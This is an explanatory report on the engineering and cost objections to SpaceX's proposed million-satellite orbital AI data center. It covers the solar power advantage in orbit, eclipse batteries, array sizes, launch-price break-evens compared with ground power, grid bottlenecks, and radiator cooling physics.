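# Engineering and cost objections to SpaceX's million-satellite orbital data-center plan

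## What did SpaceX propose, and who objected?

An orbital data center is a group of satellites whose onboard computers do the work of a data center on the ground. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, wants to build one with up to a million solar-powered satellites, a scale nobody has attempted. The satellites would run artificial intelligence (AI) for people on Earth, with roughly 100 gigawatts of computing in total. SpaceX applied for a US license in January 2026. In April, as it filed the papers for its first public sale of shares, engineers, data-center operators and financial analysts argued that the plan would fail on engineering grounds or cost far more than building on land. SpaceX presented the satellites to investors as a large part of its future before selling the shares in June.

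The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts, about what a microwave oven uses, and a gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The relevant figure for computing is IT power, the power that reaches the chips, excluding what the rest of the building or satellite uses. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Building an AI model, called training, requires many chips constantly exchanging data. A much smaller group of chips can handle inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests.

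### Why SpaceX wants to compute in orbit

Musk's reason is a shortage of electricity on the ground. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the physicist Slava Turyshev cites estimates that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and will use between 325 and 580 in 2028. That would raise their average power use from about 20 gigawatts to between 37 and 66. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity use worldwide to roughly double to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, according to NPR's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). New data centers also face local resistance, and Jonathan O'Callaghan, writing in *Aerospace America*, counted a dozen US states considering ways to curb them.

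In the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX points out that US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. It concludes that the Sun is the only energy source that can keep up with AI. According to Turyshev, the usual obstacle is the time it takes to get a grid connection, transmission lines, dependable generating capacity and equipment, rather than a lack of energy over the year as a whole. If he is right, orbital data centers would have to compete with any other way of delivering power quickly to a given site.

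SpaceX also has a commercial interest in AI that has little to do with satellites. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and accounted for $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. It already earns some AI revenue from data centers on the ground. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, and Google $920 million a month, to use GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus complex. The two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

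### Where the satellites would fly

All the satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where one orbit takes between an hour and a half and two hours. An ordinary satellite at these heights spends part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, but a sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of that. It passes nearly over the poles, and the Earth's equatorial bulge turns its plane by about one degree a day, which keeps the plane at the same angle to the Sun all year. Engineers can choose the angle so that the satellite follows the line between day and night. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes this dawn-dusk orbit as one whose plane stays perpendicular to the line from the Earth to the Sun, so the solar panels have light almost all the time.

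Only about half of SpaceX's satellites would be in sun-synchronous orbits. SpaceX gave a representative layout of 998,240 satellites in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites. The layout puts 498,740 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and the other 499,500 in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the tilted orbits pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit, for up to a third of the time, so Musk's remark, quoted by NPR, that it is "always sunny" in space does not apply to them. The layout is also very dense in places. In one group of sun-synchronous orbits, 11,131 satellites share a single ring around the Earth and would be about four kilometers apart if evenly spaced.

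### From Musk's arithmetic to the share sale

Musk began making his case in 2025 by calculating that SpaceX would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year if rockets could lift a million tonnes of satellites annually and each tonne carried 100 kilowatts of computing. In a post on X, reported in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*, he wrote that Starship, SpaceX's heavy rocket, should be able to deliver around 300 gigawatts of AI satellites a year and perhaps 500. He compared the higher figure with average US electricity consumption.

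SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026. It sought permission for up to a million satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, in layers no more than 50 km thick, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Lasers would carry nearly all the data between the satellites and to SpaceX's existing Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX also asked the agency to waive its deadlines for launching the satellites and the bond it normally requires as a guarantee of meeting them. The trade publication Converge Digest found that the application also included the million-tonne calculation but gave no details of the chips.

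Three days later SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk's explanation of the merger gave Condon and O'Brien (2026) their title, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*. His announcement, much of which Satellite Markets reprinted in *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026), repeated the calculation and estimated that space would be the cheapest place to produce AI computing within two to three years. He had made the same forecast in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he called the idea "a no-brainer" (Pashankar and Grush, *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*, 2026).

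In March Musk showed a first satellite concept, AI Sat Mini, and plans for a chip factory called Terafab. On 1 April SpaceX filed confidentially for a share sale that it hoped would raise up to $75 billion. It published an amended prospectus on 1 June. About a week later, days before trading began, Musk and SpaceX's director of satellite engineering presented a more detailed design, AI1, in a video. The sale valued SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion. A month later, Fortune judged that the orbital data centers were probably still years away.

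### Two meanings of "100 gigawatts"

Reports on the plan use the figure of 100 gigawatts for two different quantities. In Musk's calculation it is an annual rate, in which a million tonnes of new satellites each year would add 100 gigawatts of computing. SpaceX's prospectus also describes deploying 100 gigawatts annually, with thousands of launches. Musk used a yearly rate again in a February podcast, quoted by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) in *To Boldly Go*, when he said he expected "a few hundred gigawatts per year" within about five years. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), a study of how bright the satellites would look from the ground, also treats the figure in the FCC application as an annual rate.

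Other writers give the constellation's total capacity rather than the capacity added each year. A million satellites at 100 kilowatts each total 100 gigawatts, however long SpaceX takes to launch them. *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* (Fernholz, 2026) describes up to a million satellites moving as much as 100 gigawatts of computing off the planet. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives 120 gigawatts because it multiplies the same million by AI1's 120 kilowatts. The total and annual figures are equal only if each satellite weighs one tonne and SpaceX launches all million within a year.

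The gap between them widens once satellites wear out. If each lasts five years, the low end of the range Reuters gave in April, a fleet that stays at 100 gigawatts needs 20 gigawatts of replacements a year, or 200,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. A program that launches 100 gigawatts every year levels off at 500 gigawatts and five million satellites, five times as many as SpaceX asked the FCC to approve. Turyshev's figures imply that the average load of US data centers will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year until 2028. Installed capacity grows faster than that because data centers do not run at full load, but Musk's 100 gigawatts a year would still be several times the US increase.

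Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* gives AI1's power density as 70 kilowatts per ton, below the 100 that Musk assumed in his calculation and the "over 100" in the prospectus. At that density, a million tonnes of satellites would carry 70 gigawatts. One AI1 would weigh between 1.7 and 2.1 tonnes, depending on whether SpaceX calculated the density from average or peak power.

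### How large is one satellite?

AI Sat Mini, the concept from March, was larger than the International Space Station only in span, though news coverage that month often described the satellites simply as larger. Its solar arrays would span roughly 180 meters, by NPR's reading of Musk's slide, while the station is 109 meters long. Musk gave no exact measurements and called the picture a "rough approximation", as Landymore noted in *Elon Musk's Orbital Data Centers Are Staggeringly Huge*. The station is far heavier, at more than 400 tonnes. The AI1 design from June is much smaller than the March concept and shorter than the station, but its chips would draw more power than the whole station produces.

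| Spacecraft | Longest dimension | Electrical power | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 109 m | 75 to 100 kW, for the whole station | O'Callaghan; NPR |
| AI Sat Mini (March 2026) | about 180 m | 100 kW, for computing | NPR; Landymore |
| AI1 (June 2026) | 70 m | 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, for computing | Tom's Hardware |

AI1 would stand 20 meters tall, fly at about 600 km and carry liquid-filled radiators to shed its heat. SpaceX has left the choice of chips open so different makers can supply them. AI1's 120 kilowatts is a modest amount of power on the ground. Musk compared its payload with one rack, or cabinet, of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which draws around 140 kilowatts. A fairly ordinary data center that NPR visited in Ashburn, Virginia, draws about 13 megawatts (a megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts), and it would take 108 AI1 satellites to match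 it. Matching SpaceX's own Colossus sites, which have about one gigawatt, would take more than 8,000.

### What SpaceX told investors

The prospectus contains the case for orbital data centers and a long list of reasons they might fail. US securities law requires such a list, which informs buyers and protects the company from later lawsuits, as Reuters explained in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). In a draft that Reuters saw part of in April, SpaceX described its orbital computing as an early-stage effort that depended on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". SpaceX kept the phrase in the June version and added that some of the technologies its initiatives need may not yet exist.

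Such a general warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's engineers expect, because lawyers would probably advise including it anyway, but several others are more specific. SpaceX told investors that it could not easily repair or upgrade computers in orbit, so a failed part might permanently reduce capacity. It said that its satellites have shorter useful lives than the computing equipment they would carry. It needs far more AI chips than it can now obtain. It also conceded that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Starship had not yet delivered a payload to orbit when the prospectus appeared.

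SpaceX overstated one of its warnings when it wrote that nobody had ever operated or attempted to operate AI computing in orbit. NPR reported that the startup Starcloud had already launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 GPU in November 2025 and used it to run a version of Google's Gemini model. That test used a single chip, so it doesn't show how well thousands of chips would work over several years.

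SpaceX is far more confident in the summary at the front of the prospectus. It calls orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge" but claims that no other company can meet it on a large scale any time soon. It argues that Starlink has already given it the hardest part, which is mass production, laser links and the management of a large fleet. It expects to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". It is more careful than Musk about price, saying only that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less than those on the ground, without giving a year. Musk's forecast at Davos would make space the cheapest option by January 2029 at the latest, within about a year of the earliest date for the first satellites.

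### The critics

Competitors filed some of the first formal objections. Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat petitioned the FCC in March to refuse the application, and Amazon's sister company Blue Origin asked for conditions on the license. SpaceX replied that Amazon was calling the system too speculative to be built and, at the same time, a threat to competition. Blue Origin then applied to launch 51,600 data-center satellites of its own. Astronomers and many members of the public object that so many large satellites would affect the night sky and that their launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere.

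The engineering and cost objections reached a wider audience in April. On the day of the confidential filing, Joe Brock of Reuters reported doubts from five data-center specialists, including Roy Chua, founder of the industry research firm AvidThink. Brock also spoke to two satellite-industry specialists, Tim Farrar, an independent analyst at TMF Associates, and Claude Rousseau, a research director at Analysys Mason. For the cost of the whole constellation, he drew on MoffettNathanson, an equity research firm.

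Two days later NPR added four critics, three of them with experience of spacecraft. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, specializes in putting computers on satellites. Olivier de Weck is a professor of astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Rebekah Reed is a former NASA official now at Harvard's Belfer Center. The fourth, Raul Martynek, runs DataBank, a company with 75 data centers. He knows better than the others how to keep a data center running, but he also has a commercial interest in keeping data centers on the ground. Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, whom NPR quoted in favor of the idea, has the opposite interest.

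The Next Web's *Musk wants a million data centre satellites. Bezos wants 51,600* (2026) appeared on the same day and surveyed the objections on heat, radiation, communication delay and cost. The survey is useful, but it attributes many of its numbers only to "scientists" or to nobody, so those numbers need checking against better sources.

Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, finished his paper at the end of the month. It sets out the conditions under which orbital data centers could compete with those on the ground, and uses SpaceX's application as one of several examples. His model starts with the mass an operator must launch per kilowatt of IT power, then factors in how much data must travel to and from the ground, how much of the time the chips are busy, and how long the satellites last.

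## Is solar power in orbit better than power on the ground?

A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces about four times as much electricity in a year as the same panel at a sunny site on the ground. Critics of SpaceX's plan rarely dispute this, but they doubt that the extra electricity would pay for launching the panels, or that a power shortage on the ground justifies using satellites.

### Why a panel produces more in orbit

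Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. The air absorbs and scatters some of it, so a panel on the ground receives about 1,000 watts per square meter at noon on a clear day, and manufacturers rate panels at that level. Night, clouds and low sun reduce the ground panel's output far more. Engineers account for these losses with a capacity factor, a panel's average output as a share of its rated output. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by a research organization that works on the effects of AI, assumes capacity factors of 28% and 32% for ground sites and 95% for a dawn-dusk orbit.

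Together, the stronger light and longer hours let the orbital panel produce 4.0 to 4.6 times as much energy as the ground panel, within Forethought's quoted range of 3 to 5. SpaceX promises "more than five times the energy" in its prospectus, The Next Web reported. That is true only if the ground site's capacity factor is below about 27%, even assuming the satellite never enters the Earth's shadow.

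Radiation wears panels out faster in orbit. Forethought expects cheap silicon cells, the type Starlink uses, to lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. Over those five years, a panel made of them would produce as much electricity as it would in 16 to 19 years on the ground. A ground panel that lasts 20 years therefore produces slightly more over its life, but takes much longer to do so.

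### Musk's "10 times cheaper"

At Davos in January, Musk called solar power in space "10 times cheaper than terrestrial solar" because "you don't need any batteries", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* (2026). He was right that storage is the main expense of running a data center on sunlight alone. Forethought priced two ground plants that could each supply one kilowatt around the clock without a grid connection:

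- A plant with only solar panels and batteries costs $20,307. It needs 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries, enough for more than three days without sun, and the batteries make up 69% of the price.
- A plant with a gas turbine for backup costs $5,590. It needs 3.5 kilowatts of panels and 12 hours of batteries, and the turbine runs at about a tenth of its capacity.

A Starlink-type array that could supply the same kilowatt in orbit would cost $1,198 before launch. That is 17 times cheaper than the plant with only panels and batteries, but less than five times cheaper than the plant with gas backup. SpaceX could therefore reach Musk's factor of ten only against the plant without gas, and only if launches cost less than about $47 per kilogram.

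Besides supplying power at night, batteries can smooth out swings in a data center's power demand. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power drawn by servers in an AI data center can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. xAI has spent $697 million in two years on Tesla's Megapack batteries, which manage peaks at its data centers on the ground. Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, reports that Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, expects satellites to need large batteries for the same reason. SpaceX evidently plans to include batteries, because *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to its license application, lists them among the parts that each satellite will monitor for faults.

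### Which satellites would pass through shadow

In its application, SpaceX assigns different work to its two groups of orbits. Satellites in the higher sun-synchronous orbits would have sunlight more than 99% of the time and run jobs that need constant computing, while those in orbits tilted about 30 degrees would handle peaks in demand, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Converge Digest reports that SpaceX would move work between satellites as power and demand vary.

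The length of an eclipse depends on the satellite's altitude and on the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit. Turyshev uses a standard approximation for the share of each orbit that a satellite spends in shadow:

share in shadow = (1/π) × arccos( √(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β )

Here R is the Earth's radius, r is the distance from the Earth's center to the satellite, and β is the angle between the Sun's direction and the orbital plane. If β is large enough, the orbit misses the Earth's shadow.

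SpaceX's representative layout puts the tilted orbits at about 700 and 960 km. At those heights, the formula gives eclipses of up to 35 minutes in an orbit of roughly 100 minutes. The angle β never gets large enough to prevent eclipses, and even the shortest last about 20 minutes. Dawn-dusk orbits at the heights in the layout spend much less time in shadow, but the tilt of the Earth's axis still causes eclipses for 8 to 11 weeks around one solstice, for up to 13 to 18 minutes at a time. Over a year, these orbits would be in sunlight about 97 or 98% of the time, a little less than SpaceX promises in its application for the higher orbits.

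A satellite with AI1's 120 kilowatts of IT power would use about 150 kilowatts in total on Turyshev's assumptions, so it would need 88 kilowatt-hours from its battery during a 35-minute eclipse. The battery's capacity has to be larger than that, because it shrinks with age and the battery wears out quickly if fully drained. The battery would charge and discharge about 14 times a day, or more than 25,000 times in five years. Turyshev's ranges imply a battery of about 120 to 420 kilowatt-hours, weighing at least 460 kilograms, on a satellite that would otherwise weigh about two tonnes. The solar array would also have to be 50% larger than in a dawn-dusk orbit, since it must run the chips and recharge the battery during the sunlit part of each orbit.

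The satellite would still need far less storage than solar power needs on the ground. It would carry between 1 and 3.5 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of computing, compared with 80 for Forethought's plant with only panels and batteries. SpaceX could also use small batteries and switch the chips off in shadow, but its most expensive hardware would then be idle for up to a third of the time.

### How large would the arrays be?

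Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes sunlight of about 1,300 watts per square meter and panels that convert 30% of it, which gives roughly 400 watts per square meter. At that rate, one gigawatt needs 2.5 square kilometers of panels. Turyshev's base case needs 5.64 square kilometers, more than twice as much, for a gigawatt of IT power. Five differences explain the gap:

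| What Turyshev adds | Multiplies the area by | Area for 1 GW (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 400 W per square meter | | 2.50 |
| Panels that yield 300 W per square meter | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Power for the satellite's other equipment, equal to 25% of IT power | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| Losses in converting and distributing power (8%) | 1.09 | 4.53 |
| Shadow for 5% of the time, with 10% lost in the batteries | 1.06 | 4.79 |
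| Wear that leaves 85% of the original output at the end of life | 1.18 | 5.64 |

Even this area may be too small for the cells SpaceX is likely to use. Van Berkel puts the output of a third-generation Starlink satellite's array, which is about 250 square meters, at 100 kilowatts. Forethought calculated 50 kilowatts from the satellite's specifications, or 196 watts per square meter. At Forethought's output and its faster rate of wear, a steady gigawatt takes 8.1 square kilometers. Adding Turyshev's 25% for the satellite's other equipment brings the total to about 10 square kilometers.

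Better cells would shrink the arrays but cost much more. The radiation-resistant cells on traditional spacecraft lose only about 0.2% of their output a year, but Forethought puts their cost at $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for commercial silicon. A gigawatt of them would cost $50 billion or more, which is at least as much as many estimates for an entire data center of that size on the ground. An estimate that combines the efficiency of the best cells with the price of Starlink's cells is therefore too favorable to SpaceX.

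Some critics have made the same mistake in SpaceX's favor. Boon Ooi, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Goldman that a gigawatt would take roughly one square kilometer of panels, which he cited as evidence of how heavy and expensive they would be. Only 1.36 gigawatts of sunlight falls on a square kilometer, so the panels would have to convert almost three quarters of it to electricity. The Next Web's figure of about one square mile, or 2.6 square kilometers, is correct for cells that are 30% efficient but leaves out the losses in the table.

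Jeff Thornburg, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs Portal Space Systems, told Goldman that orbital data centers would require "ginormous" arrays that do not yet exist. This is a stronger objection to a single large space station than to SpaceX's constellation, which would divide each gigawatt among more than 8,000 satellites. A satellite with AI1's power would need about 680 square meters of panels under Turyshev's assumptions, or 1,200 with Starlink's cells. AI1's published dimensions are 70 by 20 meters, an area of 1,400 square meters, so either array could fit, though the larger one would leave little room for anything else in the same plane.

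### When would orbital power be cheaper?

Launching a kilogram to orbit costs about $1,500 today. According to Forethought, solar power in orbit would match the cost of a data center's own off-grid plant if that price fell to around $250, and the cost of the cheapest ground power of any kind if it fell to around $50. The two prices come from different calculations.

At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a Starlink-type array would cost about as much as the solar plant with gas backup. The array weighs 17.6 kilograms for each steady kilowatt, so launching it adds about $4,400 to its $1,198 purchase price, which brings the total close to the plant's cost of $5,590. Without gas, the ground plant is so expensive that orbit would match it at almost $1,100 per kilogram. Batteries are the most uncertain part of the comparison without gas. If their price fell from $175 to $50 per kilowatt-hour,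 the matching launch price would drop to $519 per kilogram.

Both comparisons favor orbit because they compare the full price of a ground plant with the price of an array that lasts only five years. Solar farms and turbines last much longer, and Forethought itself spreads the cost of ground buildings and equipment over 20 years when it compares whole data centers. The table uses the same 20-year life for its power plants, with 8% interest and new batteries after ten years. It also includes Forethought's design for a lighter array, which nobody has flown.

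| Ground plant | Array in orbit | Matching launch price, ground plant paid off in 5 years | Matching launch price, ground plant paid off in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with gas backup | Starlink type | $250/kg | about $80/kg |
| Solar with gas backup | Lighter design | $570/kg | about $220/kg |
| Solar and batteries only | Starlink type | $1,090/kg | about $550/kg |
| Solar and batteries only | Lighter design | $2,320/kg | about $1,200/kg |

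The longer lifetime lowers the launch price SpaceX would have to reach by about half to two thirds. Starlink-type arrays would need launches at about $80 per kilogram to compete with the plant with gas backup, close to the $50 that Forethought calculated for competing with the cheapest ground power.

Forethought based the $50 figure on the levelized cost of energy, which is the cost of building and running a power source divided by all the electricity it produces. At that launch price, orbital solar power would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than the typical unsubsidized cost of any current source on the ground. The comparison favors ground solar in one respect, because a ground solar farm's levelized cost excludes the storage or transmission that a data center needs to run at night, while a dawn-dusk satellite gets nearly continuous power at the stated price.

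### How much is cheap electricity worth?

Electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt site on the ground takes $35 billion to $60 billion to build and spends $0.6 billion a year on energy. Five years of energy would cost $3 billion, or 5 to 9% of the construction cost. The site would be paying about $68 per megawatt-hour if it ran at full power. Orbital power at $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour would save $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion a year.

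However, the energy bill excludes most of what a ground site pays for power. Van Berkel puts the site's electrical infrastructure at $14 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the construction cost, and a satellite would replace much of that with its own solar array. Spread over 20 years without interest, the infrastructure costs $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion for each five-year generation of chips. Adding the energy bill brings the five-year cost of ground power to between $6.5 billion and $7.5 billion per gigawatt.

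That sum is the most SpaceX could save if its power were free. Starlink-type arrays for a gigawatt of IT power, with Turyshev's allowance for other equipment, would cost about $7 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, which would cancel the saving. At $50 per kilogram they would cost $2.6 billion, leaving a saving of $4 billion to $5 billion that SpaceX would need to build and launch the rest of the satellites, including the radiators. Forethought puts the computing hardware alone at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, in orbit or on the ground, so even a large saving on power would change the total only modestly.

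Getting power early can be worth much more than getting it cheaply. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google for GPUs at Colossus, which has about one gigawatt of power, are worth about $26 billion a year. At that rate, opening a similar site one month earlier would bring in $2.2 billion, which is more than the cost of three years of electricity for a gigawatt site by van Berkel's estimate. Much of that revenue pays for chips and other costs, but a developer with customers waiting would still pay well above the normal price for electricity to avoid a long delay.

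### Would orbit provide power sooner?

Forethought separates the claim that space will be cheaper from the claim that construction on Earth will run into limits on land, permits or grid capacity. If those limits are severe enough, orbital data centers could find customers even while they cost more than data centers on the ground. Musk makes an extreme version of this argument. According to Brock, he says that AI will quickly exhaust the Earth's energy resources in a world where robots outnumber people.

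Forecasts for this decade do not support Musk's argument. The IEA's April 2026 update puts data centers' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The increase equals 53 gigawatts of average load, or about 11 gigawatts a year, roughly a ninth of what Musk wants to launch annually. The agency's previous report, summarized in *Energy demand from AI*, also forecast a similar total for 2030, 945 terawatt-hours. Use grew by 17% in 2025, and it would have to double within a year to match The Next Web's April claim that the IEA expected it to pass 1,000 terawatt-hours by the end of 2026.

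The delays are still serious. The IEA estimates that a data center can be ready in two to three years, but Forethought found that the wait for a grid connection reaches five years in many parts of the United States. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), an IEA presentation, shows gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. Partly because of these shortages, the IEA kept its 2030 forecast close to the previous year's despite booming investment.

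Satellite analyst Tim Farrar told Brock that it was "unrealistically negative about Earth" to assume that nobody could solve power shortages there. Roy Chua of AvidThink suggested solutions including more efficient chips, more solar power and small nuclear reactors. The IEA found that efficiency is improving, with the energy used for each AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year. But it also found that people are using AI more and that some newer applications use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, so efficiency gains may not be enough.

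On-site gas is the most common alternative to grid power. Musk's company xAI used it in Memphis, where it opened a data center in 122 days. Other developers may not match that speed, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers have long backlogs. A site that depends on its own turbines also needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. The IEA expects on-site gas to power between 15 and 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, but doubts that it will always be faster than waiting for the grid. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects the IEA tracked.

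Solar panels with batteries avoid both the grid and the turbine backlog. Forethought thinks they may be the fastest way to add a large amount of power on the ground, although they would need roughly 50 to 100 square kilometers of land per gigawatt. Such a plant is expensive, but it adds fairly little to the total cost of a data center because chips make up most of the budget. In Forethought's model, running a one-gigawatt data center entirely on solar power and batteries raises its total cost over five years by 13%, from $37.6 billion with a grid connection to $42.5 billion. Farrar's reply therefore holds up well on cost but is weaker on local opposition, which by one industry count had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025.

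Satellites would avoid the queues for turbines and transformers but not the shortage of chips. The IEA lists memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, among the bottlenecks for data centers. It expects memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and SpaceX does not plan to deploy its first AI satellites before 2028. A developer who joined a five-year grid queue at the end of 2026 would get power around the end of 2031. To beat the grid, SpaceX would have to offer that developer a gigawatt in orbit less than four years after its earliest start date.

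## Can a satellite get rid of the heat from AI chips?

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a satellite full of them must get rid of almost as much power as its solar panels collect. AI1, the design SpaceX showed in June, would have to shed at least 120 kilowatts on average. With no air or water around it, a satellite can do this continuously only by giving off infrared light from panels called radiators. This is physically possible with a panel of moderate size, though some critics call it impossible. However, nobody has yet flown radiators as light as the plan requires.

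### Why the cold of space is little help

On the ground, fans and pumps cool a computer by pushing air or water past its hot parts. The vacuum around a satellite contains no air or water to carry heat away, so it insulates the satellite like the gap in a thermos flask.

Infrared light can still carry heat away through the vacuum, but the amount depends on the temperature of the radiator and hardly at all on the temperature of space. A perfectly emitting surface at 20 °C gives off 419 watts per square meter. Deep space, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, sends back a few millionths of a watt per square meter. If space were at 50 degrees above absolute zero, the surface's net heat loss would fall by less than 0.1%.

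A radiator gives off only a few hundred watts per square meter, while a chip can produce 700 watts in an area smaller than a matchbox. Li, a blogger, estimates that the cooling surface must be about 1,000 times as large as the chip. A satellite therefore needs to spread the heat over a wide area before radiating it.

### How much heat can a panel shed?

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

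P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area of the surface and T is its temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. A flat panel with a clear view on both sides radiates from both faces, so A is twice the panel's area.

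In its April survey of objections, The Next Web estimated that radiating one megawatt of heat at 20 °C takes about 1,200 square meters of radiator, or four tennis courts. SatNews (2026) had published the same figure in March. It follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law. A panel at 20 °C that emits perfectly from both faces radiates 838 watts per square meter, so a million watts requires 1,194 square meters. A real radiator at that temperature would need more area, because it emits imperfectly and absorbs some incoming heat. But AI chips can run much hotter than 20 °C, and a hotter radiator needs less area.

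A real panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's infrared light. Forethought calculated the net effect for a panel with white paint that has an emissivity of 0.92 and absorbs 9% of sunlight. At 20 °C the panel emits 771 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, which leaves 633. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), a white paper from Starcloud, gives the same net figure, and Forethought's calculation is not an independent check on the industry's numbers.

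The calculation underestimates the heat from the Earth. It assumes the paint absorbs only 9% of the Earth's infrared light, the same share as for sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Both faces of the panel can also receive infrared from the Earth. A reader of Forethought's study corrected the result to 522 watts per square meter.

About half of the absorbed heat in the corrected version is direct sunlight, which a satellite can avoid by keeping its radiator edge-on to the Sun. The radiator then sheds about 645 watts per square meter at 20 °C, so Forethought's original figure is nearly right for a satellite that can hold this position. Staying edge-on matters more as the paint ages, because a discolored radiator that absorbed 30% of sunlight would take in 410 watts per square meter if it faced the Sun.

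The table applies the law at several temperatures. The realistic columns are for a panel coated with Forethought's paint and kept edge-on to the Sun at an altitude of 600 km, where the panel absorbs about 125 watts per square meter from the Earth.

| Panel temperature | Ideal panel for 1 MW | Realistic panel for 1 MW | Heat that a realistic 110 m² panel sheds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1,190 m² | 1,550 m² | 71 kW |
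| 40 °C | 920 m² | 1,140 m² | 97 kW |
| 60 °C | 720 m² | 860 m² | 128 kW |
| 80 °C | 570 m² | 670 m² | 165 kW |
| 100 °C | 450 m² | 530 m² | 209 kW |

An ideal radiator panel at 60 °C can be 40% smaller than one at 20 °C, and the realistic panel can be 44% smaller. SatNews quotes an industry white paper's claim that the hotter radiator can be half the size, but this is true only if the panel faces the Sun, because absorbed heat offsets a larger share of what a cooler panel radiates.

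### How hot can the panel run?

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so each step between the chip and the radiator lowers the temperature. The heat first passes through the chip's package into a metal plate. Liquid flowing through the plate carries it to the radiator, where it spreads through the panel to the surface. Turyshev writes this as a sum:

chip temperature = radiator temperature + drops across the package, cold plate, coolant loop and panel

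Designers can shrink some of these temperature drops by pumping the coolant faster, but the pumps then use more power. Forethought reports that modern AI chips slow down at around 83 to 85 °C and that their liquid coolant is usually 15 to 25 degrees cooler. It puts the practical limit for the coolant temperature at 40 to 60 °C.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* gives a similar limit for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Nvidia specifies coolant at 45 °C, which should keep the circuits at 85 to 90 °C, according to the paper. It estimates that coolant warmer than 60 °C would force the chip to slow down to stay below its maximum of 105 °C.

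Musk used a higher temperature in January, when he wrote on X that "GPUs are designed to operate at T=370K", or 97 °C. Van Berkel used that figure to estimate the size of a Starlink radiator. It may be accurate for the chip, but the radiator has to be cooler. An ideal panel needs about 50% more area to shed the same heat at 60 °C than at 97 °C.

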